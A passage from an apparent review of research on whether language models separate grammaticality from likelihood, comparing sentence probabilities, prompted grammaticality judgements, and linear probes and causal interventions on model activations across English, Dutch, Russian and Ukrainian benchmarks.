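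In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) compared preemption and entrenchment in models trained on conversations between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed either sentences like "made me laugh" or an equal number of other uses. Removing "made me laugh" made "laughed me" less probable, although preemption predicts the opposite. Training on "made me laugh" seems to have led the models to treat "laugh" like "boil", which allows both patterns. The researchers found a weak effect in the predicted direction only when they removed such sentences for all verbs. The models did learn to prefer "made me laugh", as adults do, but if preemption is how children learn this, the models learned it differently.

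A better test would teach a model one fact about a new word and measure how widely the model applies it. Wei and colleagues point out that "All of the dogs dax" is enough, in principle, to show that "dax" is a plural verb form. Researchers could add an invented verb to the training text only in short sentences like this one. Its singular and plural forms would be equally frequent, and their endings would not indicate number. Researchers could vary the number of examples, then test the verb in questions and after relative clauses, where the model has never seen it.

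If the model has a general agreement rule, its accuracy should rise in all these constructions as soon as it learns which form is plural, and should match its accuracy on familiar verbs in the same constructions. If it learns separate patterns, accuracy should rise first in the short sentences and stay low in the other constructions until the training text includes the verb in them.

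## Do prompting and probing separate grammar from likelihood better?

Most of the experiments so far compare probabilities, and a probability always reflects how likely a sentence is as well as whether it is grammatical. Researchers can also prompt a model by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or use a probe to look for the answer in its internal activations. If Katzir is right that language models have no distinction between "unlikely" and "ungrammatical", neither method should find one.

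### The dispute over asking

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight phenomena, including agreement, centre-embedding and adjective order. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

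The models were right 57% of the time, but mostly because they tended to answer yes. They did so 74.7% of the time overall, and davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and the models changed their answer from one repetition to the next about a fifth of the time. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more consistent and much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

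Some of the inconsistency may come from the models' default settings, which normally add randomness to word choice. But randomness doesn't explain the bias toward yes, because the share of yes answers rose to 85% when Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence.

A bias towards yes can hide some sensitivity to grammar. The reported figures imply that davinci3 answered yes for about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The errors did affect the model, but seldom strongly enough to change its answer from yes to no.

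A few months before these results appeared, Hu and Levy (2023) had argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that asking a model questions about language underestimates its linguistic knowledge. To answer whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to interpret the word "grammatical" and report a judgement, as well as apply what it has learned about grammar. One can instead measure the model's probabilities directly, for example by comparing "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The matching prompt quotes that phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next. Both methods would give the same probabilities if the model could report its own predictions perfectly.

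Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 items from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, with three different prompts. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences generally gave better results than any of the prompts. Part of that advantage came from having two sentences to compare, because some prompts presented only one at a time. When the prompt included both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, but it was still generally lower than when probabilities were compared directly.

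They suggested treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This fits the idea that a model can have knowledge that its answers don't show. But string probability fits Chomsky's sense of competence poorly, since it also depends on how common the words are and how likely the message is.

Dentella and colleagues replied that the models still differed from people, regardless of what prompts can reveal about a model's capacities. Unlike people, these models did not judge sentences consistently.

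Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) continued the disagreement with the same 80 sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They wrote a matching sentence for each one and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two. Both versions of GPT-3 were now right on all or nearly all the pairs, except those with centre-embedding, where people had also scored below chance (47.1%). The higher a sentence's probability was relative to its partner's, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67.

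They also questioned some of the grammaticality labels. Some sentences counted as ungrammatical because they used "themselves" to refer to one person, which many speakers accept. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" also counted as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it.

Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the question with the instructions that the human participants had received, which included the two permitted answers. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two GPT-3 versions still scored close to chance, so the bias wasn't their only problem. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants.

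Leivada and colleagues said that testing people on single sentences but models on pairs is a double standard, and pointed to the lack of a surprisal threshold for grammaticality. They also said their 2023 claim was narrower than their critics suggested and concerned only how the tested models judge grammaticality.

GPT-4 judged single sentences with the same instructions as people, so its results can settle whether a model can judge a sentence alone, which comparing pairs can't do. By the time of that test, the claim that language models can't make such judgements was already out of date.

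### When answers are better than probabilities

For recent models trained to follow instructions, Hu and Levy's result has reversed. Using FreqBLiMP, the version of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words, White and Arase asked models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one.

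This scoring removes the bias that affected davinci3. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for the grammatical sentence and 80% for the ungrammatical one, it will probably accept both, but it still gets the pair right. The result is therefore also a minimal-pair score, based on the probability of an answer instead of the sentence. It doesn't show how often the model would classify a single sentence correctly.

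The table gives the average accuracy over the three frequency bands. For the middle column, White and Arase put the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and compared probabilities as usual.

| Model | Sentence probability | With introductory sentence | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
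| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma had the highest score when asked, so the 58.9% alone would give the misleading impression that it had learned little grammar. White and Arase suggest that after instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects the format of a conversation. Gemma's average margin was still clearly positive, at about 2.3, so its sentence probabilities seem to have become noisier but kept some information about grammar.

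In White and Arase's results, instruction tuning caused a large drop in accuracy measured by sentence probability only for Gemma. Accuracy rose slightly for Llama, although they write that instruction tuning consistently lowers it.

Prompting works less well with small models. The smallest Gemma base model scored 52.9% with yes/no answers but 77.3% by sentence probability. This fits Hu and Levy's argument, since a model has to be able to answer questions before its answers can reflect its grammatical knowledge.

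The yes/no answers also show frequency effects. For the six base models that could answer the question, accuracy by yes/no answers fell by an average of 2.8 points from common to very rare words, while accuracy by sentence probability fell by 1.5 points. The difference was especially large in the paradigm that tests which verbs can leave out their object, where accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% by yes/no answers but only from 66.6% to 65.0% by sentence probability.

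The likely reason is that the models know which common verbs can omit their object, but sentence probability is too crude a measure to show it. They know less about rare verbs, and only the yes/no answers show this difference. A stable score across frequency bands can therefore mean that the measure missed most of the knowledge even for common verbs.

However, asking the Gemma 31B base model for yes/no answers did separate grammar from word frequency on one paradigm about ellipsis. As the words became rarer, the model's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.5% when measured by sentence probability, but stayed at about 92% when measured by yes/no answers.

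A high score on such questions could also come from explicit lessons about grammar. Li and Kim point out that training text may include language lessons and linguistics papers, even the BLiMP paper. A model could learn from these which sentences people call ungrammatical. People learn some rules that way too, but that isn't what linguists usually mean by knowledge of a language.

### Correct Ukrainian and common Ukrainian

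*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, November 2026) shows both a weakness of prompting and its main advantage. The researchers tested 19 models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 minimal pairs. They compared sentence probabilities, and also showed each model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which one followed the norms of standard Ukrainian. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order.

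Ten of the models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, whichever sentence it stood for. Four models chose the same sentence both times on at least 60% of the pairs, and all four were instruction-tuned. Three of them did about equally well by either method, and the fourth did slightly better by probability.

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that if a model answers by position, its score measures that preference and not its grammar. This doesn't follow, because they averaged the margin between the two letters over both orders of the sentences, which can cancel the preference. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 and the correct sentence by 1. Its margin for the correct sentence is 4 when that sentence is A and −2 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, but its average margin is 1 in favour of the correct sentence.

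Averaging over both orders cancels the preference for a letter, just as adding the margins of balanced pairs cancels a preference for "this" over "these". The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model chose the same sentence in both orders only 19% of the time, yet its averaged score was 84.6%. A model that used only position would score about 50%, so Gemma must have used the content of the sentences. But its individual answers were unreliable, and testing in only one order would have given a misleading result.

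The models did worst on the vocative, the form a name takes in standard Ukrainian when addressing someone. For example, "Oleh, come in" should begin with "Olezhe". When scored by sentence probability, the models chose the correct form only 15.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for subject–verb agreement. They also chose a wording of "raise a question" that is standard in journalism over the recommended one. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute such errors to how often the wording the models chose appears in everyday use, but they give no corpus counts.

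These labels come from reference works, so they record what is correct in the standard language. If many Ukrainians say "Oleh" when addressing someone by that name, the form may well be grammatical in their own variety, and a model that prefers it accurately reflects usage. Asking the model about standard norms can produce a different answer.

Prompting seems to have separated the two better for one model. The instruction-tuned version of Lapa, a Gemma 3 model trained further on Ukrainian, scored 98.6% when prompted. That is about 20 errors in 1,444 pairs, so even if all of them were among the 300 vocative pairs, the model chose the correct form in about 93% of those. By sentence probability, it did so in only 58%. So in many pairs, the model gave the common form more probability but identified the other one as correct. This is good evidence that a language model can distinguish what is likely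 from what a norm requires, though this norm is taught in schools and handbooks.

### Reading grammaticality from activations

A probe doesn't depend on a model's ability to answer questions. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

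Here the h values are the model's activations, the w values are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that grammatical sentences in a training set score high and ungrammatical ones score low, without changing the model. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't analyse a sentence by itself. If it works on new kinds of sentences, the model has probably done most of the analysis.

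To train their probe, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. This gave strings like "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". The probe used the activations at the last token, usually a full stop. They then tested the probe on existing benchmarks, whose errors are much subtler.

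The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. CoLA is a collection of labelled example sentences from linguistics publications. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Measure | Log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | Accuracy | 78% | 84–85% |
| BLiMP, unpaired | AUC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired | AUC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |
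| Dutch, in pairs | Accuracy | 84% | 77% |
| Dutch, unpaired | AUC | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The probe's biggest advantage in English was on unpaired sentences, where probability does badly. It also did better than asking the models directly with a few examples in the prompt, although these were base models, which are not trained to answer questions.

The probe was trained only on English, so it is impressive that it worked in other languages. In Dutch, though, it did worse than probability on minimal pairs in all four models tested. Even in English, probability did better than the probe in all six models on BLiMP's pairs about ellipsis and reflexive agreement ("themselves" versus "herself"). Matching the two sentences in a pair already removes most of what makes probability a poor guide to grammaticality, so a probe has less to add on minimal pairs.

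Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than log probability on these pairs. A probe that had learned to detect any kind of odd sentence should have done better.

### Is the probe detecting improbable text?

Shuffling or inserting words makes a sentence improbable as well as ungrammatical, so the probe might have learned to detect low probability. But its scores were only loosely related to average log probability, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. Adding log probability to the probe as an extra input didn't consistently help. The activations do contain information about log probability, though, since another linear model could predict 51% to 68% of the variation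 in its average from the activations at the last token.

These correlations don't rule out every measure based on likelihood. A misplaced word can be extremely surprising without changing the sentence's average surprisal much, so a probe that detected such jumps would correlate only weakly with the average. Lau and colleagues similarly got their best results on textbook examples by scoring each sentence on its worst word. The plausibility result is some evidence against this explanation, because "battle" is also unexpected after "The actor won the", though probably less so than a random word.

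Li and Kim tested the role of probability more directly, in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler. They average the activations of the grammatical training sentences, do the same for the ungrammatical ones, and subtract one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The result, θ, is a direction in the space of activations. The probe classifies a new sentence by multiplying each of its activations by the corresponding number in θ and adding the products. A positive total means "grammatical". Suppose, for example, that each sentence has only two activations and the averages are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so θ is (2, 1). A sentence with activations (0.5, −0.4) gets 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

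They trained this probe on the linguists' examples in LI-Adger and tested it on BLiMP. They counted it as successful on a paradigm if it beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The share of paradigms on which it succeeded rose from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Probes trained on a single paradigm often worked on quite different ones. These probes worked from the word where the sentence went wrong, but not at the word just before it, as one would hope.

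In the most important control, Li and Kim reversed the usual link between grammar and probability by training the probe on grammatical sentences only from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones only from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected only probability would then learn to classify probable sentences as ungrammatical, and its accuracy on ordinary test sentences should fall to chance or below. But accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose.

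The result is strong evidence that the probe doesn't measure string probability, but weaker evidence that it separates grammar from likelihood altogether. In the formula of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, an ungrammatical sentence's probability depends on how common its message is and how rare the error is. Choosing the most probable ungrammatical sentences mainly selects short sentences with common words and messages. Each still contains an error that is unlikely in its context. The probe could be responding to that improbability, which a minimal-pair margin could also reflect.

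Another of Li and Kim's results makes this less likely. They trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on nonsensical ones, where even the grammatical sentences contain very unexpected words. Accuracy was only 1.06 points lower on average than on plausible test sentences. A probe that responded to any surprising word should have done much worse. A better test would compare ungrammatical words with grammatical words that are equally surprising in the same position.

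The probes pick up some things besides grammar. Li and Kim tested them on 26 sets of sentences that differ in plausibility, truth, how easy they are to picture and similar properties. Probes trained on grammar succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, and probes trained on the other properties succeeded in 11.5% of tests on grammar. For comparison, probes trained on one grammatical paradigm succeeded on others in about 56% of cases.

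To see whether this overlap explained the probes' success, Li and Kim removed it. If φ is the direction for another property, such as plausibility, they calculated

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] × φ

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The new direction θ′ has nothing in common with φ. Accuracy on grammar hardly changed. When they removed the average direction of other grammar probes in the same way, accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal that matters. The probes therefore seem to respond mainly to grammaticality, with a smaller contribution from other things that make sentences sound odd.

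### Whose labels does the probe learn?

A probe can learn mistakes in the labels it is trained on, whereas comparing two sentence probabilities requires no training on labels. Wang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, check a sample of their training sentences. It rejected about 6% of the originals and accepted about 6% of the damaged copies. Some copies may have become strange without becoming ungrammatical.

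Li and Kim's training examples from LI-Adger are closer to real questions of grammar, but some of their labels are disputed, such as the one for "Sarah accurately counted the change". A few such errors won't much change an average over 1,600 sentences. But if linguists systematically rejected sentences for being rare, the probe would learn to reject them too, and a test with the same kind of labels would score those rejections as correct.

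It is also unclear why models would represent such a distinction. Li and Kim mention a proposal that tracking truth helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. They don't know whether grammatical errors cluster in the same way, but if errors do, tracking them would also help with prediction. Sinha and colleagues' finding that models predict more errors after ungrammatical sentences fits this idea. The probe might then be detecting a signal that differs from string probability but exists because it helps the model estimate probabilities.

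### Information that a model may not use

Finding grammatical information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. In Wei and colleagues' study, for example, BERT made errors on verb forms whose number a probe could detect. Probes like Li and Kim's use the difference between two averages. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, explains that this difference can be calculated for any part of a network, whether or not that part affects what the model writes.

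To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, did this for verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one construction more than another. When they edited the direction that represents this bias, the models' preferences between constructions shifted accordingly. The same activations also contained readable error signals that could have helped the models adapt to examples in the prompt, but the models did not use them when producing text.

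Verb bias is similar to the conditional probability that predicted people's judgements in Divjak's Polish study. So there is causal evidence that models use the kind of graded information about verbs and constructions that usage-based and probabilistic theories emphasise.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to look for features that signal grammatical violations across 13 phenomena. The researchers switch these features off and measure how the model's preferences change, then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. The violation features count as knowledge of violations only if switching them off affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones and leaves grammatical sentences much the same.

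Li and Kim leave the link between their grammatical direction and the model's behaviour to future work. Their probe did up to 13.4 points worse than sentence probability on minimal pairs in small models, and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. They suggest that sentence probabilities don't reflect some of the grammatical information in large models. The high yes/no scores of large instruction-tuned models are consistent with this, but nothing yet shows that those answers depend on the same information as the probe. Researchers could check by shifting a model's activations along the probe's direction while it answers. If the model uses this information, its answers about grammar should change, while its answers about which events are plausible should stay the same.
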